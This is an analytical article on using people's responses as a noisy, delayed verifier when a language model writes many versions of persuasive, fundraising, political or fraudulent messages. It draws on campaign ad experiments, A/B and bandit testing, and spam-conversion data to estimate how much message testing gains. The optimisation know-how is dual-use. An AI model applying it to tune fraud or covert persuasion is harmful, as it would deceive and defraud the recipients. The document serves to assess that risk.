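# Real-world responses as a delayed verifier for AI-written persuasion and fraud

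## What does it mean to treat people's responses as a verifier?

In research on language models, a verifier is anything that scores a model's outputs so that someone can keep the better ones. Examples include a unit test, which runs a piece of code and checks the result, and a second model trained to grade the first one's answers. People's responses can serve the same purpose for persuasive messages. Most recipients ignore a message, a few click or reply, and fewer still pay or change their minds. A sender who tries several versions and keeps the one with the best response is using the recipients as a verifier. Charities and online shops do this openly. Fraudsters and covert political campaigns can do it too, and a language model can write them thousands of versions for very little money.

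The model does not tell them which version works, though. For that they need the recipients, most of whom never answer.

### Sampling and coverage

A language model picks each word fragment at random, favouring the likelier ones, so it usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice. A model that fails at a problem on most attempts may therefore still solve it on some. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem on sets of maths and programming tasks and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, whether or not anyone could tell which answer was correct. Coverage kept rising as the number of answers grew across four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and requests from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with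 one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

In programming, that rise is a real gain because tests can identify the working fix. Drawing n outputs and using the one the verifier scores highest is called best-of-n. Maths word problems come with no such tests, so Brown and colleagues tried the usual substitutes. One was majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. The others used a reward model, which is trained on past outcomes to predict how well a new output will do. On MATH, a set of fairly hard word problems, coverage with Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in success rate from any substitute was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Almost every problem had a correct answer among its samples, but the selection methods chose a wrong one for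 more than half of them. Majority voting can't select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples.

Selectors have improved since. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) took eight attempts per task from the small model GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a related collection of software problems. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, the eight together contained a correct fix for 79.0%, and a selector built from model critics and pairwise comparisons reached 76.4%. They distinguish coverage from identifiability, which is whether the available evidence distinguishes the good candidate from the rest. They also prove that drawing more samples never adds information about which of them is good. That information must come from another source, and for persuasion the most direct source is people.

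### Verifiers that make mistakes

People are an unreliable verifier, so the recent work on imperfect ones bears directly on them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, splits success into the chance that a correct candidate exists and the chance that the system selects it, given that it exists. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, and the verifier passes a correct sample with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Then a share a = tp of all samples is correct and passes, and a share s = tp + f(1 − p) passes, rightly or wrongly. If the system submits one of the passing samples at random, its chance of being right after N samples is

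(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the success rate approaches a/s, the share of passing samples that are correct. More sampling cannot raise success above that share. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar plateau differently and calls it the saturation regime. In that paper, the usefulness of a pass/fail verifier depends on the gap between t and f, which is zero for a coin flip.

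Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tried this out on a small scale. Hou took 32 answers to each of 512 school maths questions from a one-billion-parameter model, then chose one answer per question using a grader with a controlled rate of random error. The perfect grader got 77.2% of questions right, and choosing blindly got about 21%. When the grader reversed one verdict in ten, the figure fell to 53.1%. At three in ten it was 28.7%, and at five in ten selection was worth nothing. (The formula above would put the one-in-ten case at about 70% if every question were equally hard. They are not, and on the hard ones a few false passes outnumber the rare correct answers.)

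Hou also used a grader that checked only whether an answer had the required format. Using it to choose answers got 21.3% right, no better than choosing blind, even though the grader made no random errors. A verifier can be consistent and still useless if what it measures has little to do with what the user wants.

When a reward model picks the best of n samples, increasing n can lower accuracy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows accuracy on school maths rising and then falling as n grows, because a larger set contains more answers that score well for bad reasons. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out mathematically when this happens and when best-of-n keeps improving. Pass/fail checks have a similar problem. According to *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), if a model repeatedly fails a problem and then produces one answer that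 passes, that answer is more likely than usual to be a false positive. A related effect is the winner's curse, in which the top-scoring option in a noisy test tends to be worse than its score.

Checking each candidate more than once helps only if the checks don't tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems, so asking another judge mostly repeats the error. But Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that a very weak signal is enough if the comparisons are independent. If each comparison favours the better candidate with probability ½ + σ, the chance that a majority of r comparisons gets the pair wrong is at most e^(−2rσ²). For σ = 0.05, that bound drops below 5% after about 600 comparisons.

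Here people may be a better verifier than a panel of models. Six hundred strangers who receive an email have separate moods, bank balances and inboxes, so much of the randomness in their behaviour averages out. A larger mailing doesn't remove errors that they share, however. If a lurid subject line makes everyone click but nobody pay, a sender who judges the email by clicks will wrongly conclude that it works, and will be more confident of this after a larger mailing.

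### A unit test and a person

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easy to train an AI system on a task: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and the score ranks solutions by degree. Unit tests do well on all but the last, because code mostly passes or fails. Human responses are slow and noisy, but they do better on the other three properties. Everyone can agree on whether money arrived, a sender can write to thousands of people at once, and response rates rank messages on a continuous scale. Wei's example of a task that is hard to verify is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to check. Persuasion is harder to verify than code and easier than the diet, and how close it is to either depends on which response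 the sender waits for.

The checklist also omits that a test can be repeated under the same conditions, while a person's response usually can't. Programmers can rerun a test when they doubt the result, and sometimes should, because Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky tests, which gave different results for the same code. Rerunning a test takes almost no effort and doesn't change it. But someone who has read one appeal is no longer a fresh reader for the next, someone who has paid may have no money left to give, and someone who has recognised a fraud may warn others. Each response also requires delivering a message, which for a criminal carries some risk of exposure.

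Checking a message therefore takes far more resources than writing one. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, concludes that, in general, verification limits discovery when checking candidates takes much more than generating them. For a persuader, the limit is the response budget, the total number of people whose responses they can observe while testing, which stays the same however many messages a model writes.

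### No message is correct

Brown and colleagues studied only tasks where an answer is right or wrong, and noted that creative writing may need a more subjective comparison. Persuasive writing has no correct answer either, only versions that work better or worse. For example, one version of a charity appeal might bring in five gifts per 10,000 recipients and another seven. Researchers could set a pass mark of six and compute coverage against it, but the result would depend mostly on the mark they chose.

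The quantity of interest is the true effect of the message the sender ends up using, meaning the average change it would produce across the whole population of recipients. A test gives a noisy estimate of this effect for each message, and the sender picks the message with the highest estimate. Its true effect is usually smaller than the estimate and may well be smaller than that of the best message tested. Plotting the chosen message's true effect against the number of messages tried gives the best-of-n persuasion curve.

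How far the curve can rise depends on the spread, meaning the standard deviation of the messages' true effects after removing measurement noise. If all the messages work about equally well, even a perfect verifier gains the sender almost nothing. This could well happen with messages, but not in the maths results, where right and wrong answers differ by as much as the scale allows.

Persuasion also has one advantage over maths. Each maths problem needs its own search, but a sender who finds a strong message can reuse it with millions of people who took no part in the test. This advantage disappears when a message is written around the details of one person's life, because the sender can't test several versions on that person and then use the best one as a first approach.

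### How a sender collects the verdict

The standard tool is the A/B test, which Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) describe in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*. The experimenter randomly splits users into two groups, shows one the existing version and the other a new version, keeps each user in the same group throughout, and compares the groups' averages on some metric. With several new versions, this is called an A/B/n test, which is close to best-of-n with people as the verifier. The random split matters because groups that form by themselves differ in other ways. For example, Microsoft Office 365 users who see more error messages are less likely to cancel, because heavy users both run into more errors and tend to stay.

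Kohavi and Longbotham recommend testing on at least thousands of users for at least a week, to cover a full weekly cycle. This is much slower than a unit test, but guessing is unreliable. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested on its experimentation platform improved the metric they were meant to improve. Those ideas were software changes rather than persuasive messages, but the professionals who designed them still guessed wrong most of the time. Large technology firms now run thousands to tens of thousands of such experiments a year, some of them by email, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on the method.

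A sender who only wants to choose between versions of a message doesn't need a control group that receives nothing, because ranking the versions against each other is enough. Researchers who study persuasion usually measure the single-message effect, which is the average change from showing a person one message once, compared with a control group. This measure is useful, but it describes a message before anyone has selected it over other versions.

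The metric could be any of several events: the message arrives, the recipient opens it, clicks or replies, and then pays or comes to believe something. People drop out at each step. According to M+R's *Email Messaging* (2025), a yearly benchmark for nonprofits, 0.48% of lawful fundraising emails in 2024 drew a click, and about 12% of visitors to the donation page completed it. At those rates, a test on 100,000 recipients would yield about 480 clicks and fewer than 60 gifts.

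People are more likely to do what a message asks when it takes less money or effort. TrueSense's *What the 2026 M+R Benchmarks Reveal About Nonprofit Fundraising* gives a response rate of 0.05% for fundraising email and 1.4% for advocacy email. M+R's *Glossary* (2025) defines advocacy email as email that asks for a petition signature or a similar online action. Unsolicited spam does far worse. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of spam* (2008) quotes a research paper that reported 28 sales from almost 350 million messages over 26 days, or one for every 12.5 million. A change in belief may not be visible at all unless someone asks about it.

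The responses a sender cares about most are the rarest and arrive the latest. A sender can instead score messages by clicks, a proxy that arrives sooner and more often. How well this works depends on whether clicks resemble a grader that makes some random errors or one that checks only the format.

### Choosing, adapting and training

Responses have uses beyond choosing among finished messages. A chatbot can change its approach during a conversation when the person hesitates. A developer can also train a model on past responses to write better messages from the start or to predict which ones will do well.

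Noise hurts answer selection more than training. Hou used the grader that reversed one verdict in ten for both. Selection kept 57% of the gain available with a perfect grader, while two training runs kept 91% and 106%. Training averages thousands of noisy verdicts as it adjusts the model, whereas selection depends entirely on the top score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also reports that 5% random noise did little damage in training, as long as the training method limited the size of each update. Without that limit, 15% noise led to collapse.

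Hou's study covers one small model, and the contrast is probably less stark for persuasion, because a sender can also average by showing each message to many people before choosing. This uses some of the response budget, since recipients who help measure one message more precisely aren't available for trying another. Still, choosing among messages is the use of responses that requires the least from the sender, who needs only a supply of messages, a list of recipients and a way to count responses, not access to a model's internals or a long exchange with each target. When are human responses a good enough verifier for trying many messages to matter?

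## How much can be gained by testing many messages when responses are noisy?

With a perfect verifier, the gain depends on how much the messages differ and how many of them the sender tries. Suppose the true effects of a large stock of messages follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A sender who draws n of them and keeps the best will get, on average,

mean + spread × E(n),

where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws, which is 3.078 for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. The curve is symmetric, so the expected maximum is half of that gap. For 1,000 draws, an approximation by Chen and Tyler (1999) gives 3.22, close to the exact value.

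E(n) grows slowly. Testing ten messages instead of one adds 1.54 standard deviations, the next 90 messages add 0.97, and the next 900 add 0.73. The gain from testing more messages therefore depends heavily on how large one standard deviation is.

### How much real messages differ

The best evidence on this comes from American election campaigns. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that campaigns ran through Swayable, a company that tests ads on online survey respondents. The experiments covered 617 video ads from 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, with over 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched one of the ads or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The study put these ratings on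 a scale from 0 to 100. It included every experiment of this kind that Swayable had run, so campaigns could not leave out ads that performed poorly.

Estimated effects vary partly by chance, so the raw results exaggerate how much ads differ. Hewitt and colleagues used a meta-analysis to separate chance variation from real differences between ads. The size of each experiment indicates how much its estimates should vary by chance, and any further variation reflects real differences. The table gives their results in points on the vote-choice scale. "Downballot" races are those below the presidency, such as races for Congress.

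| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Spread | 95% interval for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.85 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

(The article's text gives the 2018 spread as 1.5. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it to 1.4, which agrees with the article's own results table.)

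Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the spread averages 0.51 times the mean effect, so an ad that works 50% better or worse than average is not unusual. The main caveat is that the interval for the 2020 downballot races includes zero. A campaign chooses among ads for its own candidate, so the variation within a single experiment matters more to it than the variation across all experiments. The variation within an experiment is a little smaller, at 1.26, 0.37 and 0.33 points.

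If the ratio of 0.51 is accurate, the best of 10 ads would be 78% more effective than the average ad, the best of 100 would be 128% more effective, and the best of 1,000 would be 165% more effective. In the 2020 presidential race, the average ad would be worth about 0.8 points, the best of 10 about 1.4 points, and the best of 100 about 1.8 points. These figures assume that the campaign can identify the best ad without error.

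The features thought to make ads persuasive did not reliably predict which ads worked, so a campaign could not easily use them in place of testing. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code the ads for features that academics and campaign professionals believe matter, including tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and production quality. They then checked whether each feature predicted the ads' effects in each set of elections. Only one of 39 possible relationships was consistent and statistically significant across elections. "Pushier" ads improved opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but they had no such consistent effect on vote choice. Together, the main features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in vote-choice effects (using the corrected upper figure). Even 39% would help a campaign only if it knew in advance which features would matter that year,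 and those changed from one election to the next.

These ads probably differ more from one another than a language model's versions of one message would. Different teams made them for different candidates, with their own footage, speakers and music, while a model's responses to a single request may share most of their content. Evidence on how little such responses vary comes later. For now, 0.51 is a reasonable figure for professional video ads but probably too high for a thousand rewordings of an email.

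### Adding noise

Now suppose the sender sees only an estimate of each message's effect, made up of the true effect plus random error. Call the variance of that error v, and define

reliability = spread² / (spread² + v).

Reliability is the share of the variation in test results that comes from real differences between messages. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin flip.

The expected gain from picking the top scorer then follows in two steps. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(spread² + v), so the highest of n estimates lies, on average, E(n) × √(spread² + v) above the mean. But only part of that lead is real. If true effects and errors both follow bell curves, the best guess of a message's true lead over the average is its estimated lead multiplied by the reliability. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, use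 this same correction for product tests at Netflix. Multiplying the two and simplifying gives

true gain = spread × E(n) × √reliability.

With a fixed response budget, increasing n raises E(n) slowly but lowers reliability because each message reaches fewer people.

For simple response rates, if the spread is a fraction r of the average rate, a message needs about 1/r² responses for its reliability to reach one half. That is 4 responses when r is 0.51, 11 when r is 0.3 and 100 when r is 0.1. The less often people respond, the more recipients are needed to collect that many responses.

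### A worked example

Suppose a charity has 100,000 people on its mailing list, and its messages get an average response rate of 1%. The relative spread in response rates across messages is 30%, so a message one standard deviation above average gets a 1.3% response rate. The charity divides the list equally among several versions of its message and adopts the one with the highest response rate.

With 10 versions, each reaches 10,000 people and draws about 100 responses. Reliability is 0.90, and the chosen version is on average 44% better than the typical one. A perfect verifier would give 46%, so noise reduces the gain by only about 2 percentage points. With 100 versions, each draws about 10 responses, reliability falls to 0.48, and the gain is 52%. With 1,000 versions, each draws about one response, reliability falls to 0.08, and the gain drops to 28%, less than the charity would have gained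 with 10 versions.

The table's last column repeats the calculation for an outcome that occurs once per 10,000 recipients. Payments can be this rare or rarer, which is one reason senders look at clicks instead.

| Versions tested | Recipients per version | Gain with a perfect verifier | Gain at a 1% response rate | Gain at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 46% | 44% | 13% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 75% | 52% | 7% |
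| 1,000 | 100 | 97% | 28% | 3% |

At a 1% response rate, the gain from testing several versions of a message and choosing the best peaks at about 54%, with around 50 versions. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it peaks at about 14%, with six versions. At the lower rate, the whole mailing produces about ten responses, which is too few to give much information about the versions however the list is divided.

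A sender can avoid going past the peak by testing only some of the drafts. If a model writes 1,000 versions, the charity can delete 950 at random and test the rest. Extra drafts therefore never have to hurt, though they stop helping beyond the peak. Sudijono and colleagues prove a similar result for companies testing product ideas. When a company divides its users optimally, returns rise with the number of ideas and then level off.

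The gain depends heavily on the spread, which affects both the size of the differences and how easy they are to detect. When noise dominates, the gain is proportional to the square of the spread, so halving the spread cuts the gain to about a quarter. In the 1% example, a relative spread of 10% instead of 30% would reduce the gain to 11% with 10 versions and 8% with 100. With the 51% spread from the campaign ads, the gain would be 77% with 10 versions and 109% with 100. I think anyone who quotes a gain from testing many messages should also state the spread they assumed.

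Changes in belief are harder to test than replies, because many people would have given the favourable answer anyway. With a yes-or-no question about an evenly divided vote, the standard deviation of individual answers is 50 points. The spread in effects among the 2020 downballot ads was 0.47 points, so reaching a reliability of one half would take about 11,000 viewers per ad, compared with 1,100 recipients per version for the charity. Adjusting for each person's party and past views reduces the number of viewers needed, and Hewitt and colleagues did so where they had the data.

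### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that test results follow a bell curve. This is fine when each message draws dozens of responses, and roughly right at ten. It fails when a message draws one response or none, because response counts can't fall below zero but are occasionally much higher than average.

Working with whole-number responses instead changes the smallest tests the most. At a 1% response rate with 1,000 versions, the gain is about 33% instead of 28%. At 1 in 10,000, it is about 14% with 10 versions, 11% with 100 and 9% with 1,000, compared with 13%, 7% and 3% from the formula. (These figures assume that the sender breaks ties at random.)

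The curve doesn't fall all the way to zero, because even one response is some evidence, though weak, in a message's favour. If no message gets more than one response, the sender is choosing at random among the messages that got one, and better messages are more likely to be in that group. The average advantage is then the square of the relative spread, or 9% in this example, which is a small gain for writing 1,000 versions.

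### The winner's curse

The formula also shows that the winner's score overstates its true gain, because the apparent gain is the true gain divided by the reliability. With 10 versions and a 1% response rate, the winner appears 49% better than average but is really 44% better. With 100 versions, it appears 109% better but is really 52% better.

With 1,000 versions, the top scorer typically gets about six responses from its 100 recipients. Its true response rate averages about 1.3%, below the 6% a sender would expect from the full mailing if they took the test result literally.

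The winner's score tends to overstate its quality even if the sender runs the test perfectly, because luck affects every score and selecting the highest tends to select good luck along with quality. Testing the winner again on new people gives an unbiased estimate but uses some of the response budget. The sender can also correct for luck by multiplying the winner's lead by the reliability, but needs a record of past tests to know the spread.

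Although the winner's curse makes the sender overconfident, the top-scoring message is still the best bet when every message has had the same number of recipients, even if its lead is mostly luck. For the same reason, a sender doesn't need statistical significance. Sudijono and colleagues show that if product ideas are as likely to help as to harm, and a company wants only to maximise its average return, it should adopt any idea whose estimated effect is above zero. That corresponds to a p-value threshold of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.05. A lack of significant differences in a fraudster's or a campaign's small tests therefore doesn't show that the tests were useless to the people who ran them.

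### Fat tails

So far the true effects have followed a bell curve, which makes messages several times better than average practically impossible. But a few messages might instead be far more persuasive than the rest. Such a distribution has fat tails, and it makes testing many messages much more attractive.

For example, suppose 199 of every 200 messages get a 1% response and the other one gets 5%. The relative spread is about 28%, almost the same as in the charity example. But a sender who tests 10 messages has only a 5% chance of including one of the 5% messages. A sender who tests 1,000 messages on 100 people each will have about five of them, and the top scorer will be one of those about four times in five. The winner's response rate then averages over 4%, compared with 1.3% in the same test when response rates followed a bell curve.

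Two distributions with nearly the same spread can therefore lead to opposite advice about how many messages to test. An earlier analysis of experiments at technology firms reached a similar conclusion, which both Sudijono and colleagues and *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarise. If the quality of ideas has sufficiently fat tails, a firm should run many small tests. If the tails are thin and the firm has few users to test on, it should put them all into testing one idea. (A firm can adopt every idea that works, while a sender usually wants one winning message, so the results don't carry over exactly.)

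I don't know of good evidence on whether the effects of persuasive messages have fat tails. Hewitt and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of the ads' effects, which doesn't show how often an exceptional ad occurs. Sudijono and colleagues fitted bell curves to three groups of Netflix tests, but those tests were of product changes, not messages. The source of the messages also matters, because a model that writes a thousand small variations on one idea is unlikely to produce an exceptional one, even if exceptional messages exist.

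### Dropping losers early

The charity in the example wastes many of its recipients by continuing to send a version after a few thousand people have received it and hardly any have replied, when it already knows that version isn't the best. Bandit methods avoid this by assigning fewer recipients to weak versions as results come in. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler choosing among several machines has the same problem.

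Testing in rounds helps a lot, even when done crudely. Suppose the charity splits the same 100,000 recipients across three rounds. It sends each of 1,000 versions to 30 people and keeps the 100 that perform best, then sends each of those to another 300 people and keeps the best 10, then sends each of those to 4,000 more and picks the winner. By the same bell-curve approximation, the final choice is about 68% better than average, compared with 28% when the charity divides the list equally among all 1,000 versions and 54% at the best equal division. The early rounds are too small to find the best version, but they improve the odds that the next round tests good ones.

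Versions beyond the first 50 are useless to the charity if it divides its list equally among all the versions, but they add something if it drops the losers early. Early elimination still can't help much if the whole list yields ten responses, and it requires each round's responses to arrive before the next round begins.

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) tested bandit methods on data from Upworthy, a news site known for its headlines. Between January 2013 and April 2015, its editors regularly wrote several headlines for the same article and showed each to a random group of readers. The data include 17,681 of these tests, with 77,245 headlines, 277 million views and 3.7 million clicks. A typical headline got about 3,600 views and 48 clicks, enough to estimate its click rate to within about 14%. Headline and image tests together took up 22.9% of the site's traffic.

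Some differences between headlines were large. In one test about fracking and New York's water supply, the weakest headline got 15 clicks from 2,675 views and the strongest, which mentioned Yoko Ono, got 34 from 2,734. Survey respondents did no better than chance when Ye and colleagues showed them pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates and asked them to pick the more popular one.

The researchers used the recorded click rates to simulate different ways of choosing headlines. One was Upworthy's own approach, which was to run an ordinary A/B test on a fifth of the traffic and then show everyone the winner. Another was a standard bandit method called the upper confidence bound. It gives each headline a score equal to its click rate so far plus a margin for uncertainty, and shows the next reader the headline with the highest score. The margin shrinks as a headline gets more views,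 so the method keeps showing a headline only while it might still be the best.

With 1,000 views per headline, the bandit got 2.8% more clicks than the A/B test. With 50 views per headline, it got 1.6% more, which could have been chance. These gains are much smaller than in the charity example, partly because the average Upworthy test had only about four headlines, so there were few losers to drop. The simulation also counted all clicks, including those during testing, but a sender who plans to reuse the winner with millions of people cares mostly about how good the winner is.

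LOLA adds a language model's predictions to the bandit. Ye and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on past Upworthy tests to predict click rates. On its own, the model picked the best headline in a test 46.9% of the time, compared with 33.0% for random guessing. LOLA treats each prediction as though 1,000 imaginary readers had already seen the headline and clicked at the predicted rate. It scores each headline with and without these imaginary readers and uses the lower score, which limits the damage when the model greatly overestimates a headline's click rate.

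With 50 views per headline, LOLA got 8.7% more clicks than the A/B test and 7.0% more than the plain bandit. With 1,000 views, its advantages were 5.1% and 2.2%. Predictions are most useful when real responses are scarce, and LOLA's advantage over the bandit shrinks as responses accumulate. The model is now more than two years old and the headlines are a decade older than the model, so these results are better evidence of how predictions and responses can be combined than of how well today's models can predict.

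### What happens when writing becomes cheap

Testing also costs money that the sender could use to reach more people. Hewitt and colleagues simulated this tradeoff for a typical US Senate campaign. They assumed that producing an ad costs $15,000, each test subject costs $2.50, and an untested ad wins one net vote for every $200 of airtime. For media budgets from $500,000 to $5 million, they tried many combinations of ads and test subjects, simulated 10,000 experiments for each, and looked for the combination that won the most votes.

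The campaign should spend about 10–13% of its media budget on making and testing ads if the spread is 0.51 times the mean, about 13–17% if it is 1.01 times the mean, and nothing if it is 0.01 times the mean, since the ads are then practically identical. At the estimated ratio, testing adds 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that a campaign with $1 million would win without it, an increase of about 32%. For a campaign with $5 million, it adds 15,197 votes to 25,000, an increase of about 61%. The richer campaign gains proportionally more because it can afford a better test and then shows the winning ad to a larger audience.

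At these prices, making one more ad costs as much as recruiting 6,000 more test subjects. Suppose a language model makes the writing nearly free, as it already does for emails and text messages, while subjects still cost $2.50 each. The campaign can then spend its production money on more subjects and test as many versions as their responses can distinguish. Beyond that point, a lower price for writing makes no difference.

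In the charity example, the gain is 44% if the charity can afford to write only 10 versions. If writing is free, the best equal division gives 54%, and dropping weak versions early gives perhaps 68%. If the charity also had a million recipients to test on, the best equal division would give about 75%, with around 300 versions. Much of the value of free writing depends on how many people the sender can test it on and how often they respond.

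This favours senders with large audiences. A small group with a good language model and 5,000 recipients can write as many versions as a major campaign but can't tell nearly as well which ones work best. It could still benefit by copying the winning message from another sender's tests, if that message was public.

### From the survey to the field

The campaign figures come from people who agreed to watch a video and answered questions straight afterwards. People who see an ad on television may be distracted, and may not vote for weeks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore compared their survey results with earlier estimates of television ads' effects in real elections. As corrected in the errata, the average effect for 2020 downballot races was 1.51 points in the survey, after they converted the ratings into votes, and about 0.015 points in the field, so the survey effect was about 100 times as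 large. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) contains the calculation.

The simulation assumes that the spread shrinks in the same proportion as the average effect. If so, the best of 10 ads is still 78% better than average in the field, and the campaign should still choose it. But 78% of 0.015 points is only about one extra vote per 10,000 people, so the gain matters only to someone who reaches a very large audience.

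A ratio of 100 also explains why campaigns test ads in surveys. In the field, the differences between ads are a hundredth of the size but people's votes are just as noisy, so detecting those differences takes 10,000 times as many people. The 11,000 viewers per ad from the earlier calculation would become 110 million, far more than the number of voters in any downballot race. Campaigns can therefore compare ads only in surveys, which exaggerate the ads' effects, and they have to hope that the ranking carries over to the field.

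Hewitt and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no one has tested this assumption directly. A direct test would require measuring the effects of many different ads in real elections, which is very difficult. They cite some encouraging indirect evidence. Earlier research found that the messages that persuade best in surveys also tend to do best on measures of behaviour, and their own reanalysis of policy ads found that ads that did better in one test tended to do better again six months later.

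But the ranking could still change if some effects last longer than others. In the survey, an ad that makes a strong impression for ten minutes would beat one that people remember on election day, and surveying more people would not correct the error.

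## What do delay and quick proxies do to the signal?

A campaign that waited for election day to judge its ads would measure the right outcome too late to use the result. Most senders have a milder version of this problem.

Delay limits the number of rounds of testing, since a sender who waits eight weeks for each outcome can complete only six rounds a year. Conditions can also change before the outcome arrives.

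A sender can still test many messages at once when outcomes are slow. The wait is eight weeks whether they try one version or fifty, and versions sent on the same day face the same news and filters, which makes the comparison fairer. But the delay rules out learning from one batch before writing or sending the next.

In the earlier charity example, dividing the list equally among 50 versions gave a gain of 54%, and dropping weak versions over three rounds gave 68%. Suppose the charity also mails a much larger audience at a steady rate all year, using an ordinary version until the test ends. If responses take a week, the three-round test is better, with an average gain over the year of 64%, against 53% for the single round. If they take eight weeks, the three-round test runs for 24 weeks and averages 37%, while the single round averages 46%. The two methods break even at a delay of about five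 weeks.

### When the answer is out of date

Audiences tire of an appeal, the news changes, spam filters adapt and platforms remove accounts. Some of these changes lower the response to every message equally. The message that won the test then gets a weaker response than the test suggested, but it is still the best choice. Changes that affect some messages more than others are worse, because they alter the ranking.

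Let ρ be the correlation between the messages' true effects during the test and their true effects when the sender uses the winner. It measures how much of the ranking lasts, and testing on more people doesn't raise it. If the effects follow bell curves and their spread stays the same, the expected gain is ρ times what it would have been if the effects hadn't changed. At ρ = 0.5, the charity's expected gain falls from 54% to 27%.

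There is little evidence on how fast ρ falls. The policy ads that Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed kept some of their ranking for six months, but nobody was trying to block them. For *Spamalytics* (2008), the study behind the 28 spam sales mentioned earlier, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They compared the share of emails that got through before and after the sending computer first appeared on a blacklist. Delivery fell at most of the 10,879 email domains they examined, either because of the blacklist or because of another effect of sustained spamming, such as filters learning to recognise the content. After a test, a sender uses the winning message most, so a filter of that kind probably learns to recognise that message fastest.

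Some messages are also meant to be used only briefly. One of Storm's campaigns was an April Fool email that ran from 31 March to 2 April. If its senders had needed an outcome that took eight weeks, they would not have learned which version worked best until late May, long after the campaign had ended.

### Delay in bandit theory

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, analyzed how delay affects a sender who adapts as results come in. They measure regret, the shortfall compared with using the best single option from the start. Delay adds a fixed amount to their upper limit on regret if each option's success rate is stable, but multiplies that limit if success rates can change in any way, even as if an opponent chose them.

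The stable case is mild because the order of responses doesn't matter. A bandit method that needs another response to version A can use any response to version A, whoever it came from, so late responses can wait in a queue until the method needs them. The extra regret is at most the sum, over the weaker versions, of

(shortfall in response rate) × (largest number of its messages awaiting an answer).

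For example, a sender might mail 1,000 people a day, using two versions with response rates of 1.3% and 1.0%, and learn each result eight weeks later. At most 56,000 messages have unknown results at any time, so the delay loses the sender at most 0.003 × 56,000 = 168 responses. That is about 4% of a year's responses, and the maximum loss would still be 168 after ten years. But a campaign that lasts only eight weeks ends before the first result arrives, so its sender can't adapt at all.

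When success rates can change arbitrarily, old responses to version A may be useless for predicting how it performs now. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of the bandit method, each of which waits for the response to its last message before choosing again. Each copy therefore learns from only a fraction of the messages. If the upper limit on regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of messages, a delay of τ messages multiplies that limit by √(τ + 1). That is a factor of 10 for a delay of 99 messages and about 237 for a delay of 56,000, which is so large that the guarantee is practically worthless. These are only upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues had no proof that every bandit method must do this badly.

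The result for stable rates requires a fixed, finite set of options, independent outcomes, a delay whose length doesn't depend on the outcome, and a label on each response showing which decision it belongs to. Email breaks the third condition. A purchase eventually arrives, but a refusal is usually silence, so the sender can't distinguish "no" from "not yet" and has to set a deadline after which silence counts as a no. In the Storm data, most people who clicked did so within 24 hours, but 10% took between a week and a month. A one-week deadline would miss those late clicks, which would bias the comparison if one version drew slower responses than another.

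### Why senders watch clicks

The Storm study also shows how much rarer the final outcome can be than the early one. Kanich and colleagues ran eight of the relay machines that passed instructions to the hijacked computers, and changed the links in the outgoing emails to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites. For the pharmacy campaign, the numbers fell like this:

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
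|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

Even the 28 purchases are a proxy, because the researchers counted visits to the purchase page and took no payments.

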